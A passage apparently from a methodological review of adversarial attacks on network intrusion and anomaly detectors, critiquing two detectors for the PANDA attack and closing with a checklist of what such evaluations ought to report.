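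A more basic problem is that this detector examined the altered images before they were converted back into packets, while they still contained the grey pixels that no real packet can store. A rule that flagged any image containing a grey pixel would separate the two groups perfectly but would be useless on real traffic.

The second detector avoids this by using the timing of packets after they have been saved and re-read. It caught 1,323 of 1,342 attacked windows, with one false alarm. Since saving the packets removed most of PANDA's effect, it's unclear what the detector was responding to. The paper doesn't make clear whether its clean windows hold ordinary traffic or unaltered intrusions. If they hold ordinary traffic, the detector may just be recognising intrusions, altered or not. If they hold intrusions, the test doesn't show how often ordinary traffic would cause false alarms.

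Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about either detector, and leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who did know could aim to keep S below 0.160. If the timing columns hold 32 units of error and the other columns 68, S is 0.32, and cutting the timing error to 12 units would lower it to 0.15. But a smaller change to the timing might no longer fool the original intrusion detector, which would make the two systems together hard to evade. Testing this would require an attack against both at once.

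### The minimum to report

Anyone who evaluates an attack on an anomaly detector, or a defence against one, should report at least the following:

- Which inputs the attacker can alter and by how much, with one-sided and two-sided results kept apart.
- Evidence that the altered inputs are still harmful, and scores measured on what the detector would really receive, such as saved packets.
- The share of anomalies caught and the false-alarm rate, before and after the attack, at a threshold fixed beforehand on separate normal data. AUROC can accompany these figures but not replace them.
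- The share of alarms that would be genuine if anomalies were as rare as they are in use.
- The result of an adaptive attack, with a check that more steps don't make it much stronger and that it does at least as much damage as simpler attacks.
- Results for each product, device or type of intrusion, with the number of inputs in each.
- For time series, the number of anomalies that passed without any alarm, the delay before the first alarm, and the score of a random detector on the same measure.
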